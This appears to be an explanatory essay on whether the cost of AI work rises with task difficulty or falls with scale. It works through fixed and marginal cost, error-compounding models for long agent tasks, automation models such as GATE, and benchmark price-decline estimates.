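# Does the cost of AI capability track task difficulty or fall with scale?

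## What cost, difficulty and scale mean for AI systems

The cost of an AI capability is the money it takes to have an AI system do a given kind of task to a given standard. Most people base their expectations about that cost on the labour market, where harder mental work usually earns more. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts mean pay at $179.78 an hour for surgeons (excluding eye, bone and children's surgeons, who are listed separately), about eight times the $22.32 for general office clerks. By analogy, software that does a surgeon's work should cost much more to run than software that does a clerk's.

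The cost of AI work may not rise with difficulty the way human pay does. A surgeon's pay reflects long training that few people complete, and each surgeon can work only so many hours a week, whereas a trained AI model can run on as many machines at once as its owner can rent. Whether AI work still gets more expensive as it gets harder, or cheaper as the technology grows, is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how one defines cost, difficulty and scale.

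### Training, inference, tokens and benchmarks

Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, programs with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters that produce text one piece at a time. Training sets the parameters by running the model over large amounts of text and then over practice tasks. Inference means running the trained model to get an answer. A developer pays for training before anyone uses the model and for inference every time someone does.

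Models process text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones, and developers usually charge for their use by the token. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside programmers in June 2020, it charged $60 per million tokens, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). The price per token is a poor guide to the price of a job because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. "Reasoning" models, for example, write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) therefore multiplies each model's posted price by the number of output tokens the model uses on a fixed set of tasks.

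Failed attempts raise the cost of each success. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026), which tested AI models on robot tasks, includes failed attempts in the total cost and divides that total by the number of subtasks the model completed. If every attempt costs about the same, the cost per completed task is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds one time in four costs $4 per success, plus the cost of detecting the three failures.

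Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed method of scoring. Three appear repeatedly in the literature on cost: GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), AIME (competition mathematics problems) and SWE-bench Verified (real software repairs).

### Fixed and marginal cost

Let F be the fixed cost of building a model, which the developer pays once however many people use it. Let c be the marginal cost, the extra expense of one more use, and N the number of uses. The average cost per use is then

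F/N + c

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to build and 2 cents each time it is used. The average cost per use is $1.02 after a billion uses and 3 cents after a hundred billion, and it never falls below 2 cents. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) calls large AI models a classical example of economies of scale because the computing power and talent needed to build one cost a great deal, while a single answer costs little.

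The size of F depends partly on which costs it includes. The narrowest version counts only the final training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates the cost of a run by dividing the number of arithmetic operations by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly price. Chips never sustain their peak speed in practice, and Epoch AI assumes they reach 15% to 35% of it during the main stage of training. A run of 10^25 operations on chips that peak at 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second and rent for $2 an hour would cost about $37 million at 15% of peak speed and about $16 million at 35%.

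F is much larger if it also includes experiments, abandoned attempts and salaries. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it released GPT-5 in August 2025. They acknowledge that there is no clean way to attribute a share of this to GPT-5, since the work also drew on earlier models and will contribute to later ones. In the four months when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model, the company took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on inference, leaving about $2 billion to offset the $5 billion. A model can earn back its fixed cost only while people use it, so a short commercial life means a small N and a large F/N.

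The marginal cost c is mostly chip time. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, derives it for a simple case, a model on a single chip answering short requests. For every token the chip has to do two things. It reads all the parameters from memory, and it performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each request it is handling. One reading of memory can serve many requests at once, while each request needs its own arithmetic. If the model has P parameters of s bytes each, the chip reads M bytes and performs A operations per second, and it handles b requests together, then

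chip-seconds per token = the larger of (P × s)/(b × M) and 2P/A

Adding requests to a batch shrinks the memory term but doesn't change the arithmetic term. The two are equal when b = (s × A)/(2 × M). For an illustrative chip that performs 10^15 operations and reads 3 × 10^12 bytes per second, with two-byte parameters, this happens at about 330 requests. Beyond that, a larger batch doesn't lower c, which stays at a minimum set by the size of the model and the speed of the chip.

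Real services cost more per token than the minimum. Splitting a model across many chips gives faster answers but raises the cost per token, up to roughly three times the minimum at the highest speed Erdil's equations allow. Larger models also cost more. Among the fastest services on standard chips that Erdil looked at, a million tokens cost about 20 cents from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and about 90 cents from the 70-billion-parameter version.

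### Price and cost

Over a model's lifetime, the price customers pay has to cover the developer's costs. In the economic model of *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a developer trains a model only if the margin on each use, multiplied by expected lifetime use, at least covers the training cost. The price per use must therefore be at least F/N + c, where F is the training cost, N is the expected number of uses, and c is the developer's cost per use.

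In any one year a company can charge less than F/N + c and cover the difference with investors' money. Epoch AI, working from press reports, puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion, its inference computing at about $2.7 billion and its research and training computing at $4.1 billion. Customers therefore paid more than it cost to serve them but less than the two computing bills combined, so if one year's research counts as F, Anthropic's prices lay between c and F/N + c. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) describes such prices as subsidies that will end once public shareholders demand profits, even as underlying costs keep falling.

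Prices can also change sharply while costs stay the same. According to a reader's comment on the essay *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek temporarily cut the price of output from its V4-Pro model by 75%, from the regular $3.48 to $0.87 per million tokens. This discount is not evidence that DeepSeek's chips had become four times as efficient.

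Developers seldom publish c, and most of the evidence on AI costs consists of prices. The best check on whether prices track costs is the market for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Any firm with the hardware can sell access to such a model, so competition should hold its price close to the cost of serving it. Erdil's comparison supports this, since the Llama 3 services appeared to charge less than twice the rent on their chips.

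### Measuring difficulty

The time a task takes a skilled person is the most direct measure of its difficulty. Researchers who test AI agents on long tasks use this measure to define a model's "time horizon". It suits work that people do step by step, but it is misleading where people are slow for reasons that do not affect a machine. For example, multiplying two twenty-digit numbers takes a person many minutes and a computer almost no time.

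The comparison of surgeon and clerk is more about human expertise, which can be gauged by the training a task requires or by the pay of the people who do it. Pay is a rough gauge because it also reflects scarcity and what customers will spend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports mean pay of $171,180 a year for physicists and $206,180 for professional athletes, but few people would say the athletes' work is more intellectually difficult.

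The third measure, the benchmark score, needs no human comparison, and price studies mostly rely on it. But the same model can look strong on one test and weak on another. In Epoch AI's data, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 86% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 33% on GPQA Diamond. Scores also bunch up near the top, where a few points may represent a lot of progress. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by converting a score Y into ln(Y/(1−Y)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. On that scale, the step from 90% to 99% is about six times as large as the step from 50% to 60%. Once every serious model scores close to 100%, no conversion helps, and researchers have to find a harder test.

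Different measures of difficulty can give different results for the same task. A radiologist may need years of training to learn to read scans but only a few minutes to read one, so the task is hard if measured by expertise and easy if measured by time. Cost can therefore rise with difficulty by one measure but not by another.

### What "scale" refers to

People who say that AI gets cheaper "with scale" may mean any of three things. The simplest is more users. A larger N spreads F more thinly, without limit. It also lowers c until there are enough requests to fill the batches in Erdil's calculation. But growth can also raise costs if demand exceeds the computing capacity a company has secured at good prices. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its computing bill, which covers research as well as serving customers,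 rose from 48% to 58% of revenue. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports from the company's filing that about half of that bill went on short-term capacity, for which Anthropic pays significantly more than under its multi-year contracts.

Scale can also mean cumulative output, the total an industry has produced since it began. Producers of many goods have found cheaper methods as they gained experience, and the same may happen with AI. Cumulative output differs from the current number of users because it keeps growing even when sales are steady and N is the same each year.

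In AI research, "scaling" most often means using more computation to get better performance. A developer can train a larger model on more data, which raises F and usually c as well, because a larger model needs more arithmetic per token. Or the developer can let an existing model compute for longer on each task, which is called inference scaling and raises only c. Scaling in this sense makes each use more expensive, at least at first, whereas more users and more experience tend to make it cheaper.

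### Three cost curves

C(d, t) is the lowest cost at which any available system completes a task of difficulty d at date t. This is the cost per completed task, so it includes inference but excludes F, except for what the seller recovers through the price. The function gives three different curves.

The difficulty curve shows how cost changes from easy tasks to hard ones at a fixed date. The fixed-performance curve shows how the cost of the same task changes over time. Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of a given benchmark score fell about five- to tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* the lowest cost per completed subtask fell from $2.36 to $0.38 in 55 days. The record curve shows the cost of the best performance any system has reached at each date, so the task gets harder over time. Gundlach and colleagues find that this cost rose by a factor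 of 3 to 18 a year.

An invented example shows how all three can hold together. The figures are the cost of one completed task.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | $1 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Hard task | impossible | $50 | $5 |
| Hardest task | impossible | impossible | $300 |

The Year 3 column is a difficulty curve, in which the hardest task costs 30,000 times as much as the easy one. Each row is a fixed-performance curve. Once a task is possible, its cost falls tenfold each year. The record curve follows the hardest task possible each year, and its cost rises from $1 to $50 to $300.

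The record curve follows from the other two. Between Year 2 and Year 3 the hard task became ten times cheaper, but in Year 3 the hardest task cost 60 times as much as the hard one, so the record cost rose sixfold, from $50 to $300. Gundlach and colleagues explain their findings the same way. They note that if the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the record costs ten times more. Record costs rise whenever the frontier moves into harder tasks faster than the old ones get cheaper, and they would fall if progress at the frontier slowed while prices kept falling.

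AI can cost more on harder tasks and still be cheaper than people. Suppose a person would charge $20 for the easy task, $400 for the hard one and $5,000 for the hardest. In Year 3 the AI's cost is 0.05%, 1.25% and 6% of those amounts. The AI's cost rises proportionally faster with difficulty than the person's, but the AI is cheaper at every level.

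## Why cost might rise with difficulty, and why it might not

On a given model and chip, a token of a legal opinion takes as much arithmetic as a token of a shopping list, so difficulty doesn't directly affect the cost per token. Harder work costs more only if it needs a larger model, more tokens or more attempts. People who expect cost to rise with difficulty think these quantities must grow quickly as tasks get harder. Those who doubt it think developers can hold them down, or that the work people find hard doesn't require them to grow.

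### Tasks ranked by the computation they need

Some economists who model automation rank all work on a single scale by how much computation it needs. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, do this to study how wages change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task a person can. They break jobs into small units. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, grading problem sets and reading students' facial expressions. Each unit has a complexity i, which they prefer to interpret as the number of arithmetic operations a machine needs to perform it. The index I is the highest complexity that machines can handle, and it grows exponentially, as computing power has.

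One might expect a task that takes a thousand times as many operations to cost a thousand times as much, but the baseline model does not work that way. If k is the capital and ℓ the labour that firms put into task i, the amount of the task they get done is

k + ℓ if i is below I, and ℓ alone if i is at or above I

In Korinek and Suh's model, a unit of capital does the same amount of work in every automated task, however complex. Complexity determines when machines can do a task, but not what the task costs once they can. Cost is therefore flat across difficulty up to a threshold, I, beyond which machines cannot do the work at any price. Korinek and Suh set the productivity of capital to one throughout as a normalisation, so the flat line is a modelling convenience and provides little evidence about real costs.

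Harder tasks do cost more in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model that simulates how investment in AI turns into automation and economic growth. Its tasks run from i = 0, the simplest, to i = 1, the most complex. In slightly simplified notation, the computation needed to match one human worker at task i is

R(i) = 10^(γ₀ + γ₁ × i) × (the larger of 1 and Q(i)/G)^m

where G is the size of the largest training run so far, Q(i) is the size of run at which task i becomes as cheap as it can be, and γ₀, γ₁ and m are constants. The part before the multiplication sign is a floor that rises exponentially with complexity. If γ₁ were 2, a task at i = 0.9 would need ten times the computation of a task at i = 0.4. The rest is a surcharge on tasks that are too hard for the largest model to do efficiently. The model can still do them by computing for longer, up to a limit. If the task at 0.9 called for a training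 run ten times larger than any so far, and m were 1, the surcharge would be another factor of ten, and the task would need 100 times the computation of the easier one.

In GATE, each tenfold increase in computation brings roughly the same extra share of tasks within reach, so Q(i) also grows exponentially with i. Costs therefore rise more steeply among tasks at the edge of what AI can do than among tasks it does easily. They also fall over time, because larger training runs remove the surcharge and better chips and software make computation cheaper. Epoch AI assumed the exponential floor. It also assumed that all work fits on one scale, which it acknowledges is a simplification.

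Cost need not rise with difficulty indefinitely. Korinek and Suh consider a scenario in which human tasks have a maximum complexity because the brain's computing capacity is finite. If cost follows computation, the cost of using a machine for the hardest human work would then be limited too.

### How errors add up on long tasks

An agent that works alone for many hours has many chances to go wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He treats a long task as a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt. The agent has the same chance of failing in each equal stretch of work, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each second. Ord measures the length of the work by the time a skilled person would need to do it.

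Let h be the agent's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. A task of length 2h consists of two stretches that the agent survives with probability one half each, so it succeeds a quarter of the time. For a task of length L,

probability of success = 2^(−L/h)

If attempts are independent, the agent needs 2^(L/h) of them on average for one success. Let c be the cost of running it on an hour's worth of human work. A full attempt costs c × L, and

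cost per success = c × L × 2^(L/h)

A person paid w an hour costs w × L for a task that takes L hours. The cost ratio, the AI's cost divided by the person's pay, is (c/w) × 2^(L/h), which doubles each time the task gets longer by h. The AI and the person cost the same when L = h × log₂(w/c).

Suppose h is 4 hours, c is $3 and the person earns $100 an hour. The agent is then cheaper on tasks of up to about 20 hours. A 24-hour task takes 64 attempts at $72 each, or $4,608, while the person costs $2,400. Halving the computing cost c raises the break-even length by only four hours, from 20 to 24, whereas doubling h raises it to 40.

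In practice few people would run a 24-hour job 64 times from the beginning. They would look at the work along the way and have the agent redo only the part that went wrong. If someone checks every s hours, at a cost of v per check, there are L/s pieces. Each attempt at a piece costs c × s + v, and each piece needs 2^(s/h) attempts:

cost per success = (L/s) × (c × s + v) × 2^(s/h)

L now appears only as a multiplier, so the cost grows in proportion to length, as the person's cost does. With a $20 check every four hours, the 24-hour task has six pieces. Each piece takes two attempts on average at $32 an attempt, for a total of $384. Checking every four hours is close to the cheapest schedule for these figures. Hourly checks would bring the total to about $657, and checks every twelve hours would bring it to $896.

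The saving depends on the checks finding every error. Suppose half of all attempts at a piece succeed and a check catches nine in ten failures. Then 5% of attempts fail but pass the check, so one accepted piece in eleven is bad, and 44% of finished six-piece jobs contain at least one hidden error.

The total cost also depends on what each check costs. Checking accounts for $240 of the $384, and free computing would not reduce that part. If a check cost more than $188, or nearly two hours of the $100 worker's time, the four-hour pieces would cost more than having the person do the whole job. Difficulty can raise the total by making checks more expensive. An automatic software test may cost pennies, while a difficult legal argument needs review by another lawyer, whose time is expensive. If checks were free and constant, the cost would fall towards c × L, which is $72.

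### Whether the failure rate stays constant

Soon after Ord's proposal, Hamilton (2026) objected that constant risks are rare in other fields. People are much more likely to die in infancy than in the years that follow. He fitted the data on AI agents with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for risks that change over time. In terms of the time horizon it reads

probability of success = 2^(−(L/h)^κ)

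When κ is 1, this is Ord's model. When κ is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the early part is more likely to finish. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest AI models.

With κ at 0.7, the 24-hour task takes about 11 attempts instead of 64. These are the costs per success for four lengths of task, with the same h, c, v and wage as before:

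| Human time | Whole attempts, constant failure rate | Whole attempts, κ = 0.7 | Checked every 4 hours | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $24 | $24 | $64 | $400 |
| 24 hours | $4,608 | $817 | $384 | $2,400 |
| 40 hours | $122,880 | $3,872 | $640 | $4,000 |
| 80 hours | $252 million | $67,800 | $1,280 | $8,000 |

The figures for whole attempts leave out the cost of checking which attempt succeeded. At $20 per attempt, checking would add $1,280 to the $4,608. In Hamilton's version, the agent becomes more expensive than the person at about 40 hours instead of 20, but its cost still grows much faster than the length of the task. The cost also depends heavily on κ. At κ = 0.6 the 24-hour task costs about $550, and at 0.9 it costs about $2,330, almost as much as the person.

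Ord accepted Hamilton's correction and pointed out that if the risk of failure is concentrated at the start, agents are less reliable on short tasks than his own model implied. An agent with a four-hour horizon and a constant failure rate would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about three and a half minutes. With κ at 0.7, it would reach 99% only on tasks of 34 seconds or less.

The data may not show a falling failure rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the same success curve can arise when every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are riskier than others. If an agent has a horizon of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, it succeeds on 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. If all tasks shared a single constant failure rate, success would instead fall from 45% to 20%. The agent therefore seems to become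 less likely to fail as it works, although its failure rate never changes within any task.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on long tasks, has run many of its tasks several times with each model. Zhao reports that 83% of these sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. So an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

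This makes the retry formula unreliable. In the extreme case, an agent always solves half the tasks of a certain length and never solves the rest. Its success rate is 50%, so the formula gives two attempts per success. But one attempt is enough for the tasks it can solve, and retrying never helps with the others. Cost then looks like Korinek and Suh's flat line with a cliff at the end. The cost curve for current agents probably lies between this one and the exponential.

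Zhao found no evidence in METR's data that failure rates fall during a task. In the older of METR's two data releases, the estimates for all five of the strongest models suggested that the rate rises. This interpretation assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested that assumption separately by having two small open-weight models carry a number through a chain of multiplications and additions. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. gpt-oss-20b did worse by 31.5 percentage points on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96. A good part of the effect came from the models having to read longer lists of numbers.

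When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second 24 steps as a separate task, with the correct starting value, its error rate fell back to its level on short chains. Cutting work into checked pieces may therefore save more than the formula suggests, since the pieces are easier as well as shorter. But a chain of sums is very different from an agent's usual work, and something has to supply the correct starting value.

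### Copying an expert

The cost of training has to be paid again for each new human expert. If it cost $1 million to train a surgeon who then worked for 60,000 hours, the training would account for about $17 of each hour's pay. A developer who spent $1 billion to give a model the same skill, and sold ten billion hours of it, would need to recover only 10 cents an hour in training costs, because copying the model costs almost nothing. Copying also removes the scarcity that raises surgeons' pay.

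But each copy needs a chip to run on. In an extension of their model, Korinek and Suh treat computing power as a kind of capital that takes time to build up. When AI suddenly becomes able to do a large group of tasks, there is at first almost no computing power to do them with, so people keep doing most of the work. During this shortage, chip owners can charge what a person would charge for the same output, so the price of AI work follows human wages even if the work is trivial for the machine. The return on computing power drops sharply, to that of any other capital, only when there are enough chips to replace everyone on those tasks.

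### What is hard for people and what is hard for machines

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that some abilities people find effortless, such as seeing, take a great deal of computation. This is known as Moravec's paradox. Korinek and Suh add the reverse case, in which a basic computer does an arithmetic operation in one step while the brain probably needs the equivalent of billions.

Wages depend on what is hard for people. If the cost of AI depends instead on what is hard for machines, it might not follow wages, and could fall as wages rise. For the economics teacher, grading problem sets could be cheap to automate and reading students' faces expensive, although universities don't pay extra for reading faces. The cost of automating a whole job would then depend mostly on the part that needs the most computation.

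The paradox is evidence against using a worker's years of training or hourly pay to guess where a task falls on GATE's scale, but not against GATE itself, in which cost rises with computation. Tasks that were easy for older computers are also not necessarily easy for large language models. At two operations per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations to write a single token, even if that token is the answer to 2 + 2. A model can avoid this by handing the sum to a calculator program, so the amount of computation a task takes depends partly on which tools the AI system has.

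### Paying for difficulty in advance

The surcharge in Epoch AI's formula shrinks as the largest training run grows. A developer facing a hard task can either run the current model longer on each use or train a bigger model that needs less computation per use. Training the bigger model is worth it if the saving per use, multiplied by the number of uses, exceeds the extra training cost. If an extra $900 million of training cuts the cost of a task from $10 to $1, it pays for itself after 100 million tasks. Over a billion tasks, the average cost is $1.90 per task, including the extra training.

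How often a task comes up can therefore matter as much as how hard it is. If millions of people need a hard task done, developers will train models to do it cheaply. An equally hard task that comes up a few hundred times a year will stay expensive to run, unless a model trained for other purposes happens to do it well.

Larger models cost more per token, so they save money only if they need fewer tokens or fail less often. That is more likely on hard tasks, so a small model can be cheaper on easy ones. Epoch AI mentions this possibility but leaves it out of GATE, where the largest model does every task, because it expects the effect to be modest.

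### An assumption about slopes

One model of firms takes a position on the whole question by assumption. In Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, a firm gives each task to whichever worker, human or AI, costs less after an allowance for risk. For an AI system the risks are unreliable output, legal trouble and damage to the firm's reputation. Leaving risk aside, the costs per unit of time for workers at the lowest level of the firm are

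human: B + a × skill

AI: T/n + M + a′ × capability

Here B is basic pay, T the cost of training the model, n the number of deployments that share that cost, and M the cost of running the model. The key assumption is that a′ is no larger than a, so an extra unit of capability adds no more to the cost of the AI than an extra unit of skill adds to a person's pay.

Suppose a person costs $20 an hour plus $10 for each point of skill, and the AI costs $50, including its risk allowance, plus $4 for each point of capability. The person is cheaper on work that needs fewer than five points, and the AI is cheaper on anything harder. If the AI cost $12 for each point instead of $4, it would always be more expensive than the person, and the gap would widen as the work got harder. Whether skilled or unskilled work is more exposed to competition from AI therefore depends on how fast the AI's cost is assumed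 to rise with capability.

Banerjee and colleagues call such conditions "maintained assumptions of the model, not universal empirical laws", but they offer evidence to make this one plausible. The evidence about humans is strong, with studies across many countries finding that each year of schooling raises pay by 8% to 12%. For AI, they cite the rapid fall in the price of inference while models improved, and research showing that developers can improve a model without simply making it bigger, by dividing training computation better between its size and its data.

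Neither of these AI findings measures a′. Prices can fall over time whatever the slope is at a single date, as in the invented example of three tasks over three years. In the model, the cost of training a more capable system is part of T/n rather than the slope, and T/n becomes negligible only if n is large.

The assumption is weaker than it sounds because it compares cost increases in dollars, not proportions. In Year 3 of that example, moving from the easy task to the hardest added about $300 to the AI's cost and $4,980 to the person's, so the assumption held even though the AI's cost rose 30,000-fold and the person's 250-fold. The assumption is little help in judging whether AI costs rise steeply with difficulty, but it may be enough for a firm that only wants to know whether to give the work to an AI or a person.

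### What the arguments predict

The cost ratio is the best measure for comparing most of these arguments. A 24-hour task costs more than a one-hour task whether a person or a machine does it, so a rise in dollar cost alone proves little.

| Argument | What measurements should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Cost follows computation, as in GATE | At one date, costs rise steeply with complexity, most of all near the frontier. Tasks near the frontier also become cheaper fastest as models grow. |
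| Complexity only decides when AI can do a task | Costs hardly differ among the tasks AI can do, and extra attempts rarely rescue the ones it can't. |
| Errors add up, and the agent starts again after each failure | The cost ratio doubles with every extra time horizon of length, or grows somewhat more slowly if κ is below 1. |
| Errors add up, and someone checks the work along the way | The cost ratio is the same for long and short tasks. It is higher where checking takes expert time. |
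| Copies are cheap but chips are scarce | Prices stay close to human wages while chips are short, and drop sharply once there are enough. |
| Moravec's paradox | AI costs have little to do with the pay or training of the people who do the work. |
| Training replaces computation at use | Among equally hard tasks, common ones are cheaper than rare ones. |
| AI's cost slope is no steeper than the human one | The gap in dollars between a person's cost and the AI's moves in the AI's favour as the work requires more skill. |

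## What price series show about a fixed level of performance

Several of these arguments include claims about how quickly a task gets cheaper once some AI system can do it. Researchers measure this by holding performance fixed and tracking how the price changes.

### The threshold method

A researcher picks a benchmark and a score. For each date, the researcher lists the models on sale that reach at least that score and takes the lowest price among them, which is the fixed-performance price. The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of that price. If P(s, t) is the lowest price at date t of any model that scores s or more, the line is

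ln P(s, t) = a − g × t

If t is in years, the price falls by a factor of e^g each year, so a g of 2.3 means a tenfold fall each year. The result is a fixed-performance curve in which a benchmark score replaces the difficulty d.

*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gives an early estimate of this kind. It tracks the price of the cheapest model that scores at least 42% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. In November 2021 only GPT-3 scored that high, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later the cheapest such model was the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, at 6 cents, a thousandfold fall, or tenfold a year. For a score of 83%, which GPT-4 first reached in March 2023, the price fell 62-fold in about 20 months, or roughly 12-fold a year.

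Appenzeller looked only at models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and averaged the prices of input and output tokens. He warned that prices might start to fall more slowly, and that developers can train their models on MMLU questions, deliberately or by accident.

### Why one method gives both 9-fold and 900-fold

In March 2025 Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI applied the method to six benchmarks. They set each bar at the score of a well-known model and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the bar. For GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, the PhD-level science questions, these were the models that set the price:

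| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these six prices falls from about $53 to about 8 cents, or 40-fold a year. The first and last prices alone give about 27-fold a year. The line is steeper because most of the decline came in the six months between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The required score is also low, since random guessing scores 25% on GPQA's four-choice questions.

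The 900-fold figure is for the price of matching GPT-4o's score of 53% on the same test. GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024, and in December Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, reached the same score for 12 cents, a fall of about 62-fold in seven months. Extending a line through the four prices in that period to a full year gives a fall of about 900-fold, but no observed price fell that far. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines were the most recent and might not persist. The 9-fold figure covers a longer period, the 18 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 71% on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems.

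### Counting every token

Appenzeller and Epoch AI both tracked the price per token, which can fall while the price of an answer rises. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens to answer a question, while a new reasoning model costs $2 per million and uses 10,000. The token price is five times lower, but an answer costs 2 cents instead of 1. To avoid this problem, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied each model's prices by the number of tokens it used on the benchmark. Most later estimates use a cost per question or per task.

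Wrong answers add to the cost too. At a fixed score this doesn't affect the trend, because the cost per right answer stays a constant multiple of the cost per question (a third more at a score of 75%). It does matter when comparing models with different scores, so Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, use the expected cost of one correct solution, which they call the cost-of-pass. They then take the lowest cost-of-pass among all available models and a human expert. If an expert charges $50 for a problem and a model charges 50 cents per attempt but succeeds once in 200 attempts, the model's cost-of-pass is $100, so the lowest is the expert's $50. A later model that charges the same per attempt but succeeds one time in five lowers it to $2.50.

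This measure gives a task a price before any AI can do it, whereas a threshold series has no price until some model reaches the score. Gundlach and colleagues report that Erol's team found the cost-of-pass fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and 3.2-fold a year on the 2024 AIME, a harder mathematics competition.

In *Cost-of-Pass*, small models were the best value for basic arithmetic-style problems, large models for questions that need a lot of knowledge, and reasoning models for complex quantitative problems, even though reasoning models cost more per token. Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer seldom improved accuracy enough to justify the extra cost.

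Some of the fastest cost declines are on programming tasks. On WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, or 64-fold a year. This estimate depends heavily on how the trend line is fitted. Ordinary regression, which treats all the scatter in the data as error in the cost, gives a halving time of 2.4 months, or 33-fold a year. Treating the scatter as error in the date gives 1.7 months, or about 146-fold a year. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, the same two methods give 31-fold and more than 3,000-fold a year.

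Two actual WeirdML prices suggest a rate nearer the low end. GPT-4 cost about 60 cents a task in June 2023, and by the summer of 2025 Llama 3.3 70B matched its score for 0.14 cents. The price fell about 430-fold over two years, or roughly 20-fold a year.

### Fitting all the scores at once

Gundlach and colleagues used prices that the Internet Archive had saved from the website of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, and for each model the team took the lowest price from any provider. They had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test.

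They fitted one equation to each benchmark instead of a separate line for each score:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(Y/(1−Y)) + β₂ × t

Y is the model's score and t is the date. β₁ measures how much more a better score costs at a given date, and β₂ measures how fast the cost of a given score changes. The equation assumes that cost falls at the same rate at every score.

The main estimates leave out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, because a buyer has no reason to choose it. The table shows how many times cheaper a given score became each year, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

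| Benchmark | Best-value models | Best-value open-weight models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.8 (2.1 to 6.8) |
| AIME | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 7.0 (3.7 to 13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models | 1.6 (0.4 to 6.9) |

The intervals are wide. For software repair, which is closest to paid work, the data fit anything from a price rise of nearly 50% a year to a 32-fold fall. An AI system that repairs software rereads the same code many times, and providers charge less for tokens that a model has recently read. This rereading is a large part of the cost, but Gundlach's team had no historical prices for it and applied current ones to earlier dates, which also makes the estimate less reliable.

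The team also found slower declines on every benchmark when they looked at all models instead of only the best-value ones. They suggest that many developers were aiming for other things, such as faster answers or skills the benchmark does not test. Among all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, with an interval that includes no fall at all. Someone who always switches to the best deal will therefore see prices fall much faster than someone who picks a typical new model.

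Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower than Epoch AI's. They count all the tokens a model uses, they start in April 2024 and so miss the first year of rapid price cuts, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

### The 13-fold estimate

Roodman and Emberson (2026) extended the evidence to mid-2026 in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI. They calculated the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. On average, the cost of a given score fell 47% a quarter. At that rate, a score costs about 8%, or one-thirteenth, of its original price after a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08).

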